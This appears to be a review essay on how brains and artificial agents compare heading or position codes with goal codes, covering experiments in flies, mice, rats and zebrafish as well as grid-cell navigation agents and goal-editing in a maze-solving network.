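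Half the width of the structure represents half a circle, so stimulating two sites separated by that distance should make the fly switch between headings about 180 degrees apart. The average difference across 16 flies was 166 degrees, compared with the 173 degrees predicted from the laser's exact positions. In ten control flies without the light-sensitive channel, the headings at the two sites overlapped much more. Between stimulations, the experimenters aimed the laser at a part of the brain without the channel, so the total light stayed constant and could not act as a signal.

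Each fly held a consistent bearing for each site, but the bearings differed between flies, as expected if the goal signal uses the same fly-specific compass as the EPG bump. Flies also walked faster when they faced the predicted goal direction. Those that were standing still when the laser came on took longer to reach that direction, or were less likely to reach it. These results fit better with a goal signal that steers a walking fly than with a laser that simply forces turns.

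The size of the shift is close to the prediction, but the experiment is a weak test of its sign. A comparator's endpoint should move in the same direction as the goal code, but when the shift is 173 degrees, a fly that moved its heading 173 degrees the wrong way would end up only 14 degrees from the predicted heading. With a shift of 90 degrees, the two outcomes would have been 180 degrees apart. Ordinary walking supports the predicted sign, since the FC2 bump follows the bar in the same direction as the EPG bump when flies change their bearing by themselves. With only two sites, the experimenters also could not show that larger shifts of the goal signal produce larger changes of heading.

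The FC2 bump may reflect the goal without storing it. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the bump drift while the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged, and suggest that the goal may be stored in the strength of connections onto the FC2 cells. Other cells may also carry goal signals, and Westeinde and colleagues count dozens of candidate types in the fan-shaped body. In *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation*, silencing one type, hΔC, made flies worse at keeping an upwind heading while they smelled an odour.

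### How 24 cells subtract one angle from another

A PFL3 cell adds its two inputs, and its firing rate then rises more and more steeply as the sum grows. Take a cell that prefers heading *a* and goal *b*. If the fly's heading is *h* and its goal is *g*, the summed input is

*x* = cos(*h* − *a*) + *w* cos(*g* − *b*)

where *w* is the strength of the goal input relative to the heading input. Mussells Pires and colleagues estimated *w* at 0.63 from recordings of single cells.

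The steepening is essential. If firing were simply proportional to *x*, the cosines would cancel when added up over cells with evenly spaced preferences, and the total would be the same for every heading and goal. The simplest steepening curve is a square. Squaring *x* gives a term that multiplies the two cosines together, and this term is large only in cells whose heading input and goal input are both high. Added up over the cells, these products are proportional to

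cos(*h* − *g* − (*a* − *b*))

The wiring makes *a* − *b* roughly the same for all the cells that drive right turns, so their total depends only on the difference between heading and goal. The cells that drive left turns have about the same offset in the opposite direction. If the offset is *s* and angles increase clockwise, the right-hand total varies as cos(*h* − *g* + *s*) and the left-hand total as cos(*h* − *g* − *s*). Subtracting left from right gives

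2 sin(*s*) sin(*g* − *h*)

This is the sine rule for turning, built from additions and a bend in the response curve.

In the wiring diagram, *s* is about 67.5 degrees. When the fly faces its goal, both totals are 0.38 and it does not turn. When it faces 30 degrees to the left of the goal, the right-hand total rises to 0.79 and the left-hand total falls to −0.13 (both relative to their average), so the fly turns right. The real curve is not a square, but any curve that steepens has a similar effect. In the full model, which takes each cell's preferences from the wiring diagram, the heading at which the fly stops turning matches the goal with a standard deviation of 0.06 degrees across all goal directions.

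Recordings support most of this. The two groups of PFL3 axons were most active when the fly faced about 70 degrees to one side or the other of its goal. An imbalance between them preceded the corresponding turn by about 100 milliseconds. Westeinde and colleagues found that the goal changed how strongly a cell's firing rate depended on heading but not how strongly its voltage did, so the nonlinearity arises where voltage is converted into spikes. The model of Mussells Pires and colleagues explains 95 per cent of the variation in the averaged firing rates but about 30 per cent of the moment-to-moment variation, probably because spikes are noisy. Its fitted offset was 48 degrees, compared with 67.5 in the wiring diagram. Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest technical reasons for the difference, such as a misjudged preferred heading, and use the wiring-diagram values in the full model.

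Models of the insect brain, including the one by Le Moël and colleagues with its stored food vector, predicted this arrangement before anyone had recorded from the fly's PFL3 cells, and the fly results matched the prediction. *A computational model for angular velocity integration in a locust heading circuit* connects a simulated locust compass to a steering circuit of the same kind, with a fixed goal direction, and identifies likely locust counterparts of FC2 and PFL3.

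### Activating and silencing PFL3 and PFL2

Stimulating the PFL3 axons on one side of the brain made the fly turn to that side in 92 per cent of trials. Equally strong stimulation of PFL1 cells, which look similar but have different connections, had no such effect. Activating PFL3 changes the output of the comparison between heading and goal without changing either code. The experiment therefore shows that PFL3 cells can cause turns, but it gives no prediction of where the fly should end up.

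Silencing PFL3 had a modest effect, partly because the available genetic tools reached only about ten of the 24 cells. Mussells Pires and colleagues tested the flies with wind from six directions. Depending on the method, flies with silenced cells remembered between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer of the six directions than controls did. Simulations that silenced 7 to 17 cells produced a loss of about this size. The effect was clear with one genetic line and one toxin, but weaker with another line (P = 0.07) and another way of silencing (P = 0.15). In one of the two main runs, the silenced flies were also worse at facing upwind while the air was still blowing, which takes no memory. They still did worse on the memory test when the experimenters compared only flies with similar errors during the wind, so poor steering does not fully explain the effect.

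PFL2 cells have nearly the same inputs as PFL3 cells, but each one connects to both sides of the brain. When Westeinde and colleagues activated PFL2 cells with ATP, the flies turned faster, often in an unpredictable direction, and flies that had been walking forwards stepped backwards. In undisturbed flies, PFL2 activity was lowest when the fly faced its goal and highest when it faced the opposite way.

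PFL2 activity helps when a fly faces directly away from its goal, where the sine rule produces almost no turning. Engineers call this problem false nulling, because a device that follows the rule can get stuck pointing the wrong way. Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turn quickly in this position, and that jumping the scene by 180 degrees produces turns at least as fast as jumping it by 90. In their model, PFL2 activity pushes a descending neuron into the steep part of its response curve, which amplifies any small difference between left and right but doesn't choose the direction of the turn. PFL2 cells may also partly explain why the FC2 experiment worked, since each switch between sites put the new goal almost directly behind the fly.

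The gain also changes with the state of the fly. Many flies didn't correct every jump of the scene, and the analysis of corrected jumps by Westeinde and colleagues includes only 157 of 701 jumps of 90 degrees and 91 of 624 jumps of 180 degrees. They propose that the brain strengthens the inputs to PFL2 and PFL3 when the fly is committed to a direction and weakens them when it is exploring. Consistent with this, corrected jumps during steady walking produced larger voltage changes in these cells than uncorrected jumps during wandering. But the explanation makes the comparator hard to refute on any single trial, because a fly that ignores a shifted code may just have low gain. The comparator therefore has to be tested on trials that experimenters choose before they see what the fly does.

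### Signs and sizes

The table compares the results with the endpoint shifts that a comparator predicts. For a heading code, the endpoint is the direction the fly settles on.

| Perturbation | Predicted change in final heading | What the flies did |
|---|---|---|
| Bar jumps by 90 degrees, and the heading signal follows | 0 | Turned back to the old heading in the analysed trials; Mussells Pires and colleagues required this for the strict analysis |
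| Heading signal jumps by *e* | −*e* | Turned in the predicted direction; the signal returned fully in 40 per cent of trials (Rayshubskiy and colleagues) |
| Goal signal moves by 173 degrees | +173 degrees | Changed heading by 166 degrees on average (Mussells Pires and colleagues) |
| Both signals move by the same amount | 0 | No result |

The heading experiment gives good information about the sign of the fly's turn but little about its size, and the goal experiment does the reverse. Rayshubskiy and colleagues measured whether the bump returned, not how far the fly's body turned from its original direction. If the bump moves one degree for each degree that the fly turns, which is a reasonable assumption for a working compass, a full return means that the body has turned by −*e*, as predicted. A direct test would be to plot the final heading against the size of the jump and check for a slope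 of −1.

Together, the two stimulation experiments rule out most alternatives to a comparator, including steering by the sight of the bar and a learned turn for each heading. Moving the FC2 bump redirected flies immediately, without training on the new direction.

### What nobody has done yet

Nobody appears to have run the cancellation test, which shifts both codes by equal amounts in one fly. Published experiments have not shifted the two codes separately in one fly either. The EPG and FC2 recordings during virtual rotation came from different flies, and the stimulation experiments came from different laboratories. Mussells Pires and colleagues did not record the EPG signal while they stimulated FC2, and Rayshubskiy and colleagues did not record FC2 while they made the EPG signal jump. We therefore don't know whether each intervention left the other code unchanged.

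The PFL3 model predicts that the test would succeed, because rotating both bumps by the same angle changes which cells are active but leaves the left and right totals nearly the same. The PEN1 experiment uses ATP and the FC2 experiment uses light, so one fly could in principle carry both the ATP-gated and light-gated channels and receive 90-degree shifts of the heading and goal signals, separately and together.

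Timing would be the main difficulty. A heading shift lasts only until the fly corrects it or a landmark resets it, whereas the goal shift lasts as long as the laser is on. Rayshubskiy and colleagues also found that in a given fly, the ATP puff tended to send the bump to the same place, so the size of the jump depended on where the bump had been. They timed their puffs to get large jumps. An experimenter could instead time them to get jumps the same size as the goal shift.

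Flies may face a similar test in normal life. The offset between the bump and the bar can change over time, according to *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*. Such a change shifts the heading code, so a fly with a fixed goal code should change its bearing. Westeinde and colleagues suggest that the process that first sets the goal signal might keep updating it, so that both signals drift together and the fly keeps its bearing. Recording both bumps in one fly over several days would show whether they drift together.

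Landmarks matter for all these experiments. In the FC2 and virtual-rotation work, the bar was on the screen throughout, apart from a 90-degree gap behind the fly. It kept the EPG signal tied to the scene, which *Continuous integration of heading and goal directions guides steering* describes as the normal state when landmarks are present. This helps when the aim is to move only the goal. It also makes a virtual rotation a teleportation, after which the heading code re-localises almost at once and is never left in error.

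In their methods for the PEN1 experiment, Rayshubskiy and colleagues describe a treadmill but no visual display. If the flies had no landmarks, only their own turning could systematically bring the bump back, which makes the result easier to interpret. With a bar on the screen, the bump could have returned without any turning, because the fly saw the bar. The experiment would then need to separate the two effects, for example by measuring how quickly the bump returns while the fly stands still.

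### From a direction to a place

A fly whose goal signal points north keeps walking north, because comparing its heading with a goal angle does not specify when to stop. In the simulations in *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex*, an insect that remembers only the heading it had when it last saw its target tends to walk past the target in a straight line. When the model also stores the target's location by path integration, the insect no longer does this, and its success rate rises to 95 per cent.

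Mussells Pires and colleagues speculate that the FC2–PFL3 circuit also steers insects to places. An earlier stage would compute the direction from the insect to the place, the FC2 bump would represent that direction, and PFL3 would compare it with the heading as usual. On this view, navigation always ends with a comparison of two angles, and distance affects only the earlier stages.

This proposal can be tested. Suppose a fly remembers food ten centimetres north and ten centimetres east of where it stands, at 45 degrees. If the fly walks ten centimetres north, the food is now due east, at 90 degrees, and the FC2 bump should have turned by 45 degrees. If the fly is only holding a bearing, the bump should stay where it was.

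Varying the distance to the goal would also show whether a shifted code represents location or heading, but no fly experiment has yet used a goal at a distance.

The height of the FC2 bump might in principle encode the distance, as the height of the activity pattern does in some models that store a vector. Mussells Pires and colleagues found that the bump's height varies with how fast the fly walks, how fast it turns and how steadily it holds its heading, so a search for a distance signal there would have to account for all three.

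## Changing position codes in the brains of mice and fish

The fly's heading and goal signals both represent directions, and experimenters could shift each one because they sit in separate cells. Mice have place cells, whose activity marks a location, and experimenters can try to shift the location these cells represent. Few groups have done so. *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits* (2024), a review, mentions only a limited number of studies that manipulated single hippocampal cells while recording from their neighbours.

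### Activating place cells with light

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, trained mice to run on a wheel that moved them along a two-metre virtual corridor with landmarks. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait three seconds and lick three times in a reward zone between 160 and 179 centimetres. Licking more than ten times elsewhere or running into the back wall ended the trial. Trained mice succeeded on 61 per cent of trials.

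The mice's hippocampal cells carried two added genes, one for a protein that brightens when the cell is active and one for a light-sensitive channel. In the first 15 minutes of a session, the team recorded about 600 neurons, of which about 140 had a place field (a stretch of corridor where the cell fires). For that day's stimulation, they then chose either cells whose fields covered more than half of the reward zone, cells whose fields covered more than half of a "start zone" between 21 and 49 centimetres, or cells with no place field. For ten minutes, a laser activated the chosen group for one second whenever the mouse passed the 105-centimetre mark. The team aimed at nearly 50 reward-zone cells per session, and about 15 responded reliably.

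If the stimulation simply replaced the position code, stimulating reward-zone cells would move the code about 64 centimetres ahead, and the mouse should stop and lick at once. Stimulating start-zone cells would move the code about 70 centimetres back, and the mouse should look for the reward around 239 centimetres, which is past the end of the corridor.

Stimulating reward-zone cells made the mice lick early, around the 105-centimetre mark (12 sessions, 8 mice). The increase was larger in sessions where more of the targeted cells responded. Stimulating start-zone cells didn't have this effect (9 sessions, 7 mice). Stimulating cells without place fields didn't either (10 sessions, 6 mice), although more neurons responded in those sessions than in the others. General excitation of the hippocampus therefore doesn't explain the licking.

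Stimulating start-zone cells made the mice spend more time beyond the reward zone than before and run past it more often than in the reward-zone sessions. Overshoots increased in six of the nine sessions, and on those overshoots the mice licked much less in the reward zone. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some mice were relying on path integration on some trials, and that the stimulation reset the integrator to an earlier state, which the landmarks did not fully correct.

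The direction of the overshoot fits a comparator, but some of the overshoot may have another cause. Start-zone stimulation also reduced the number of trials that ended early because of too much licking, and a trial that ends early cannot end in an overshoot. The size of the shift in the position code is unknown. The back wall makes a 70-centimetre overshoot impossible, and the team measured how far the activity pattern departed from normal but did not convert this into centimetres. The cells that normally fire near 105 centimetres also remained partly active, so the code may have represented a mixture of two places.

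The effects of stimulation lasted beyond the trial in which it happened. Over successive trials with stimulation of reward-zone cells, the mice began to slow down before they reached the 105-centimetre mark. This happened before the position code could have shifted, so the mice must have learned to expect something there. Place fields also moved, including those of cells that the laser had not targeted. The fields clustered around the reward zone before stimulation and around the middle of the corridor afterwards. After sessions in which reward-zone cells were stimulated, the mice licked less in the real reward zone. Experimenters who want to isolate the shift from these later changes should therefore analyse the first few trials separately.

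### Position or goal?

In this corridor the reward zone is also the goal, so the cells that fire there may carry either code. The mouse should stop at 105 centimetres whether the laser moves the position code from 105 to 169 or the goal code from 169 to 105, so the early licking does not show which code changed.

Robinson and colleagues address part of this problem. Some hippocampal cells respond to reward wherever it is, but these are rare, and the team estimates that they activated only one or two of them per session. Cells that respond to a combination of place and reward are harder to exclude. *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior* (2024) lists reward and goal locations among the features that the hippocampus encodes alongside place.

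The overlap between position and goal codes may extend to ordinary place cells. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded place cells in rats that repeatedly chose which way to go on a maze. Each cell's firing depended on the rat's direction of travel as well as its location, and the cell's preferred directions converged on a point. These points clustered near the goal and moved towards it when the researchers changed its location. If mouse place cells behave the same way, activating a group of them changes position and goal signals together. The fly's circuit does not mix these signals at the stage where experimenters intervened.

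Place cells can also represent somewhere the animal is not. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, connected rats' hippocampal activity to a virtual arena, and the rats reached arbitrary goals by producing the activity pattern for a remote place. Coulter (2024) rewarded rats for producing such patterns and found that the represented location often jumped straight to the target. A rat that does this presumably still knows where it is. Robinson's mice might likewise have licked because the laser evoked a memory of the reward zone, even though their estimate of their own position stayed at 105 centimetres.

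The start-zone result is better evidence for a position code because no reward was ever there. It doesn't establish a comparator, though, because the reward never moved, and a learned map from place to action would produce the same errors. Some navigation to a fixed goal may not need the hippocampus, as *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports.

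A variant of the experiment could activate cells that are not tied to the reward. If the laser activated cells for 130 centimetres as the mouse passed 105, the position code would jump 25 centimetres ahead, and the mouse should look for the reward 25 centimetres early, at about 144. Activating cells for 80 centimetres instead should make it look 25 centimetres late, at about 194, which is still inside the corridor. The laser would need precise aim, since Robinson and colleagues think they probably activated some cells outside the layer they were imaging. *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo* (2026) describes a way to reduce such stray activation in the hippocampus of awake mice.

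To separate the codes fully, an experimenter would also have to shift the goal code without perturbing the place cells. The frontal cortex is one place to try this. *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior* (2015) proposes that the hippocampus compares an intended response with its outcome, which would put at least part of the comparison in the same tissue as the place cells.

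### Teleporting rats with a light switch

An experimenter can also change the position code without touching the brain, by changing which room the rat appears to be in. Jezek, Henriksen and colleagues (2011), in *Theta-paced flickering between place-cell maps in the hippocampus*, trained six rats in two boxes that differed only in their lights. Box A had white lights under the floor and box B had green lights along the walls. At first the boxes stood side by side, joined by a passage, so that the rats could learn by walking between them that they were different places. Later, a single box with both sets of lights, kept in one spot in the room, served as either A or B.

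In the test, the researchers switched the lights 169 times, every 40 to 60 seconds, while they recorded from place cells. The maps of the two boxes were almost unrelated, so the researchers could tell from the activity at any moment which box it represented. The map for the new box usually appeared within a second, but for several seconds afterwards the activity sometimes flickered back to the old map. The researchers divided the recording into cycles of the theta rhythm, a brain wave that repeats about eight times a second. Such flickers made up 1 to 3 per cent of cycles before the switch and 10 to 15 per cent in the five seconds after the new map first appeared.

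The two maps rarely blended. Only 1.25 per cent of cycles matched both, fewer than in 970 of 1,000 simulations in which each cell followed one map or the other independently. After a change of room, a rat's position code would therefore tend to be either right or completely wrong at any instant, rather than growing steadily more accurate with every step. Its average error would still fall over the first few seconds, so an experimenter who averaged over trials would miss this.

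This experiment can't show whether the flickers affected navigation, because the rats had no destination. They ran around collecting cookie crumbs that the researchers threw into the box every 10 to 20 seconds. The Kavli Foundation's *Researchers Find Memory is Organized in Millisecond Packets* bases its claim that the rats "truly believe" they have moved on the brain activity that encodes their position.

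Hidden food would provide a behavioural test. Suppose the food is in the north-west corner of box A and the south-east corner of box B. A rat heading north-west when the lights change from A to B should turn round, and might hesitate during a flicker. But the turn would not isolate the position code, because the lights change both the room and the relevant goal. The rat's location within the box also stays the same, so the switch is not a shift by a known distance that a comparator could convert into a predicted endpoint.

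Repeated teleportation also has lasting effects. *Context-independent expression of spatial code in hippocampus* (2022) reports that the map of the absent box sometimes recurs spontaneously, and more often after a series of light switches. The animal's position code therefore behaves slightly differently in later trials of such an experiment than in earlier ones.

### Zebrafish that swim back

Larval zebrafish show the behaviour that the rat experiment lacked. They swim in short bursts and drift with the current in between. In *A brainstem integrator for self-location memory and positional homeostasis in zebrafish*, Yang, Zwart and colleagues (2022) found that the fish later make up for the drift.

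The researchers held each fish still over a moving visual pattern and let its attempts to swim control the pattern. In each trial, they first moved the scene as if a current had carried the fish several body lengths forwards or backwards, or not at all, while its swimming had no effect. After a five-second pause, the fish faced a steady backward current and could swim against it. A fish that responded only to the present current would have stayed ahead of or behind the path it would have taken without the displacement. Instead, the fish swam more after a backward displacement and less after a forward one, and their paths converged after about ten seconds. They did this without needing landmarks, so they must have stored the displacement for at least 15 seconds. The fish drifted slowly in every condition, so the undisturbed path they returned to was itself moving.

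Yang and colleagues recorded from more than 100,000 neurons per fish and identified a cluster in the medulla, part of the hindbrain, which they named SLO-MO. Some of its cells became more active after backward displacements and others after forward ones, and the difference lasted for over 15 seconds. Activating three to seven "backward" cells made the fish swim further when the current came five seconds later. Activating "forward" cells made them swim less far, and activating neighbouring cells that did not encode location had no effect (15 fish). The "backward" and "forward" effects are both in the direction expected of a comparator.

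Destroying either type of cell with a laser eliminated the correction in both directions. The fish still swam against the current, and the surviving SLO-MO cells still responded to motion, but their responses no longer lasted. SLO-MO cells inhibit the inferior olive, which sends signals to the cerebellum. Destroying olive cells also eliminated the correction, but SLO-MO cells still stored the displacement, so storing the displacement is separable from acting on it.

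Neither study separates a position code from a goal code. Yang and colleagues interpret the olive's activity as the difference between the fish's original location and its present one. But the original location is zero displacement, so the circuit needs to store only one quantity, the current displacement, as a homing ant might.

### A memory of place or of current?

The stored quantity may not be a position. Tanaka and Portugues (2025), in *Algorithmic dissection of optic flow memory in larval zebrafish*, replicated the basic effect in fish that could move their tails, then asked whether the fish take their own swimming into account, as a path integrator must.

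They exposed 30 fish to the same five-second current in every trial and varied the visual feedback, so that each swim moved the scene between half and one and a half times the normal amount. After a two-second pause, they measured how hard the fish swam against a second current. A fish that remembered its location should have swum less if its earlier swimming had carried it further forward. Among trials with the same number of swimming bouts, the amount of feedback made no detectable difference. These comparisons covered trials with at most three bouts, so the differences in distance may have been small. But a similar experiment on turning, with a threefold difference in feedback, also gave no sign of the predicted effect.

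Tanaka and Portugues conclude that the fish remember a smoothed estimate of the current's recent speed, and that SLO-MO and olive cells probably hold this estimate. A second result supports this conclusion. When the scene rocked back and forth during the pause, the earlier displacement had little effect on swimming after about six seconds, even though rocking adds up to zero movement and should not disturb an ideal path integrator. However, olive cells still carried a trace of the earlier displacement, so its effect on swimming may be lost further downstream.

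Yang and colleagues changed how far each swim moved the scene and found that the paths still converged, which seems to favour a memory for place. But Tanaka and Portugues note that zebrafish also use visual feedback to adjust each bout while it is under way, which could make up for the change without any record of position. Activating SLO-MO cells doesn't settle the matter either, because a fish should swim harder whether it wrongly places itself too far back or overestimates the backward current.

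Combining the two experiments could show whether "backward" cells store position or an estimate of the current. Suppose activating these cells makes a fish compensate for a six-millimetre displacement. If the cells store position, the fish should stop compensating after six extra millimetres, and doubling the distance covered per bout should halve the number of extra bouts. If they store an estimate of the current, the extra effort should fade with time, however far the fish has travelled.

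Zebrafish may keep a fuller position code in the forebrain. *A population code for spatial representation in the zebrafish telencephalon* (2024) reports place cells there in freely swimming larvae, and evidence that these cells combine self-motion with information from the surroundings. They are better candidates for shifting the position code in two dimensions, although a fish that can see landmarks may correct the shift quickly.

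## Swapping the goal code of a grid-cell navigation agent

In the mouse experiments, nobody could tell how far the laser had moved the position code, or whether the same cells also carried the goal. An artificial agent can avoid both problems if its designers give the two codes separate inputs, because a researcher can then overwrite either one exactly. *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) reports the founding experiment of this kind, in which a DeepMind team replaced an agent's goal code with a false one. The agent is now dated and was built for small simulated rooms, but few later agents separate the two codes as cleanly. The team built it to test a theory that Barry had developed with Bush and colleagues, in which a brain subtracts one grid pattern from another.

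### Two networks and a stored code

The agent tracks its position with a grid network, a recurrent network whose output passes through a layer of simple units. Banino and colleagues first trained this network alone, on the movements of simulated rats in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. It received the rat's speed and turning rate and was trained to output the corresponding activity of artificial place cells and head direction cells. After 15 seconds of running, its position estimate was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 for an untrained network. The team classed 129 of the layer's 512 units as grid-like. Other units resembled head direction cells, or border cells, which fire along walls.

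A second recurrent network, the policy network, chooses the actions. At each step it receives the agent's position code, which is the activity of the grid network's layer. Banino and colleagues call this the current grid code. It also receives the agent's goal code, or goal grid code, which is the activity that the same layer had when the agent last reached the goal. The goal grid code is all zeros until the first arrival. The policy network's other inputs are the last reward, the last action and a processed camera image. Only the policy network learned from rewards. The grid network learned to report the agent's position, so its training would not have made its code favour rewarded places the way a mouse's place cells may.

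The main test resembled the Morris water maze, in which rats swim to a hidden underwater platform. The agent started at a random place in a square arena 2.5 metres wide and had to find an unmarked goal. Each arrival earned ten points and teleported the agent to another random spot, from which it could return and score again. The goal moved after each episode of 5,400 steps (90 seconds). The agent typically wandered until it first found the goal, then returned almost directly each time. It averaged 289 points per episode, or about 29 arrivals.

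Each teleport left the position code wrong because no movement signal accompanied the jump. The agent corrected the code using a vision module, a network that learned to predict place-cell and head-direction activity from the camera image. The grid network received these predictions on only about 5 per cent of steps, much as an animal sees a landmark now and then. It learned to use them to re-localise after a teleport and to correct the drift caused by noise in its movement signals.

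### Four tests of the goal code

In the first test, Banino and colleagues froze the weights of a trained agent and let it reach the goal six times. They then replaced its goal code with the code from a random point the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that point, though there was nothing there, and circled it, much as a rat in a water maze circles the spot where the platform used to be.

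This is a real shift of the goal code, since the false code was one that the network produces naturally. By the sixth arrival, the policy network could also have remembered the true goal by itself, but the new input overrode any such memory. The result rests on an example path, with no average distance given between the false goal and the centre of the circling.

The team also trained an agent that never received the goal code. It averaged 123 points, compared with 112 for a standard agent with neither grid code. An accurate position code was of little use without a record of where the goal was.

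In the third test, a probe, Banino and colleagues fitted a linear model to the policy network's activity between 9 and 21 steps after a teleport, once the agent had had time to work out where it was. From this activity they could read out both the distance to the goal and its compass direction. Both readings were more accurate than in a control agent that used place cells. That control agent scored 238 even though it received its true location at every step. When the readings were less accurate, the agent also homed less accurately, but the correlation was only about 0.22 in magnitude, or roughly 5 per cent of the variation. The probe shows that the policy network contains the quantities a comparator would compute, but not how much the agent relies on them.

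Finally, the team silenced parts of the goal code. An agent that had always received a complete code might have failed whenever any units were missing, so they trained a new agent with a random 20 per cent of the goal-code units switched off, choosing a new set every 100 training steps. The average score was 126.1 with the most grid-like quarter of the units silenced, 152.5 with a random quarter silenced, and 151.7 with units whose activity was patchy but not grid-like silenced.

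Lesioning the grid-like units may have done more damage than lesioning random units partly because it also removed head-direction signals. The random lesions spared units strongly tuned to head direction, because the agent needs them, but the paper describes no such protection for the grid-like units. In the original path-integration network, 14 of the 129 grid-like units were also tuned to direction.

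### The half that is missing

All four tests concern the goal. Banino and colleagues did not give the policy network a false current grid code, so their result is one half of a double dissociation. The false goal shows that the agent goes to the location its goal code represents. The paper's central claim, that the policy network compares the two codes, also requires the agent to take its own location from the current grid code.

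The agent might get its location from something other than the current grid code. The policy network sees the camera image, which shows the walls and a coloured cue, and an agent that located itself by sight would also have walked straight to the false goal. The agent with both codes scored 289, the agent with only the current code 123, and the agent with neither 112. These scores do not settle the question because they do not include an agent with the goal code but no current code. If that agent scored close to 289, the current grid code would be nearly redundant.

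If the current grid code always placed the agent half a metre too far east, an agent that compares this code with the goal code would circle a spot half a metre west of the goal, while an agent that locates itself by sight would reach the goal as usual.

Supplying the false position would take more work than supplying the false goal did. The goal code is constant during a trip, so one substitution is enough. The current code changes as the agent moves, so at every step the experimenter would have to supply the code for the place half a metre east of the agent's true position. This is feasible because an agent with frozen weights can first roam the arena while the experimenter records its code at each place. The recordings would also have to match the agent's heading, since the layer contains head direction units.

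The experimenter would also have to insert the false code between the two networks. If they altered the grid network's internal state instead, the vision module would start correcting it within about 20 steps, early in a trip to the goal that takes around 190. An outside group would first have to rebuild the agent, because DeepMind did not release its source code, citing proprietary components.

Some relevant data may already exist, since the position code becomes wrong about 29 times per episode. Just after a teleport, the grid network still represents the goal, where the agent was a moment before, so the position and goal codes agree and comparing them gives no direction. As the position code re-localises, it passes through partly wrong estimates. A researcher could check whether the agent's early steps head for the goal from its true location or from the location its position code represents.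 The probe analysis excluded the first eight steps, which are the most useful for this test.

### Did training produce the grid cells?

DeepMind's announcement, *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), reported that grid-like units "spontaneously emerged" in the network, a claim that started a long argument. The paper itself noted that the units appeared only when the team trained the network with dropout, silencing a random half of the layer at every training step.

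Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate. Most learned to estimate position to within ten centimetres, but few developed even one grid-like unit. Whether grids formed depended on how the network had to output its position. Networks that output coordinates, or the activity of place cells with simple bell-shaped fields, did not form grids. Grids formed when each target place cell had a ring of inhibition around its field, and then only for particular settings. Real place cells lack this ring. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the designers had in effect built the grid cells in. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete adds that networks without these special outputs still solve the path-integration task.

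Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, defend the link between path integration and grid cells but criticize the 2018 network, whose units they found to be no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Their own networks formed regular hexagonal grids when trained on the ringed targets with units that could not have negative activity.

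Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They call the 2018 units "somewhat griddy", but conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells when they must path-integrate, encode position well and obey biological limits such as low firing rates. The exact necessary conditions are still unclear. They also describe an unsolved puzzle that standard trained networks can path-integrate without their grid cells. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* by removing units, and found that path integration depended on units with band-like activity and did not need the grid cells.

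The dispute has little bearing on the false-goal result, because the team replaced the whole code, whatever its units looked like. It does weaken the lesion result. If the units scored no better than smoothed noise, "the most grid-like quarter" may not be a natural group. The score is also an unreliable way to pick units. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave 30 grid-like units on average, with a standard deviation of 19. In one network, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the count from 58 to 542. The 2018 lesion impaired the agent more than either control lesion, so the silenced units contributed something, but their hexagonal pattern may not have been the reason. It would be better to shift such an agent's position code by moving the whole layer, as the team did for the goal.

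Sorscher and colleagues also found that when a simulated rat walked through a removed wall and out of the training arena, most of the 2018 network's activity froze at the values it had at the boundary. Yet when Banino and colleagues took agents trained in mazes 2.7 metres square and tested them without retraining in mazes 2.7 by 4.25 metres, the grid-cell agent scored 366.5, well above the place-cell agent's 175.7 and the standard agent's 219.4. If the agent's grid network also froze at the old boundary, its position code was wrong in about a third of the larger maze, and the agent must have navigated there in some other way. It may have used sight, because the goal in these mazes was a visible object. The agent's grid network also received occasional input from the vision module, so it may have tracked position better than the bare network. Giving the agent a false current grid code would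 have shown how much it depended on that code.

### Later agents with a movable goal

Later work has mostly perturbed the goal code rather than the self-position code. *EDEN* (2025) trains robot-navigation policies on grid-cell activity, but it tests how well the policies learn and how well the grid code can be predicted from camera and motion data. Neither test changes either code during a trip.

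Mini and colleagues edited the goal of a network that was not designed to have a separate goal input. The network steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. It has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it chooses each move from an overhead image of the whole maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

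About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They copied the activations of these 11 channels from one maze into another and looked at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The network's preferred move there changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Because the second figure is not zero, the channels must carry a little information besides the cheese's location.

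The researchers could also redirect the mouse by manually setting one activation in one channel to a high value at the point corresponding to a chosen square. The mouse often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn and calculated the average probability per step of following the direct path. It was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong or wasted move about 1 per cent of the time, though it could still get there less directly. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese somewhere that the researchers did not find.

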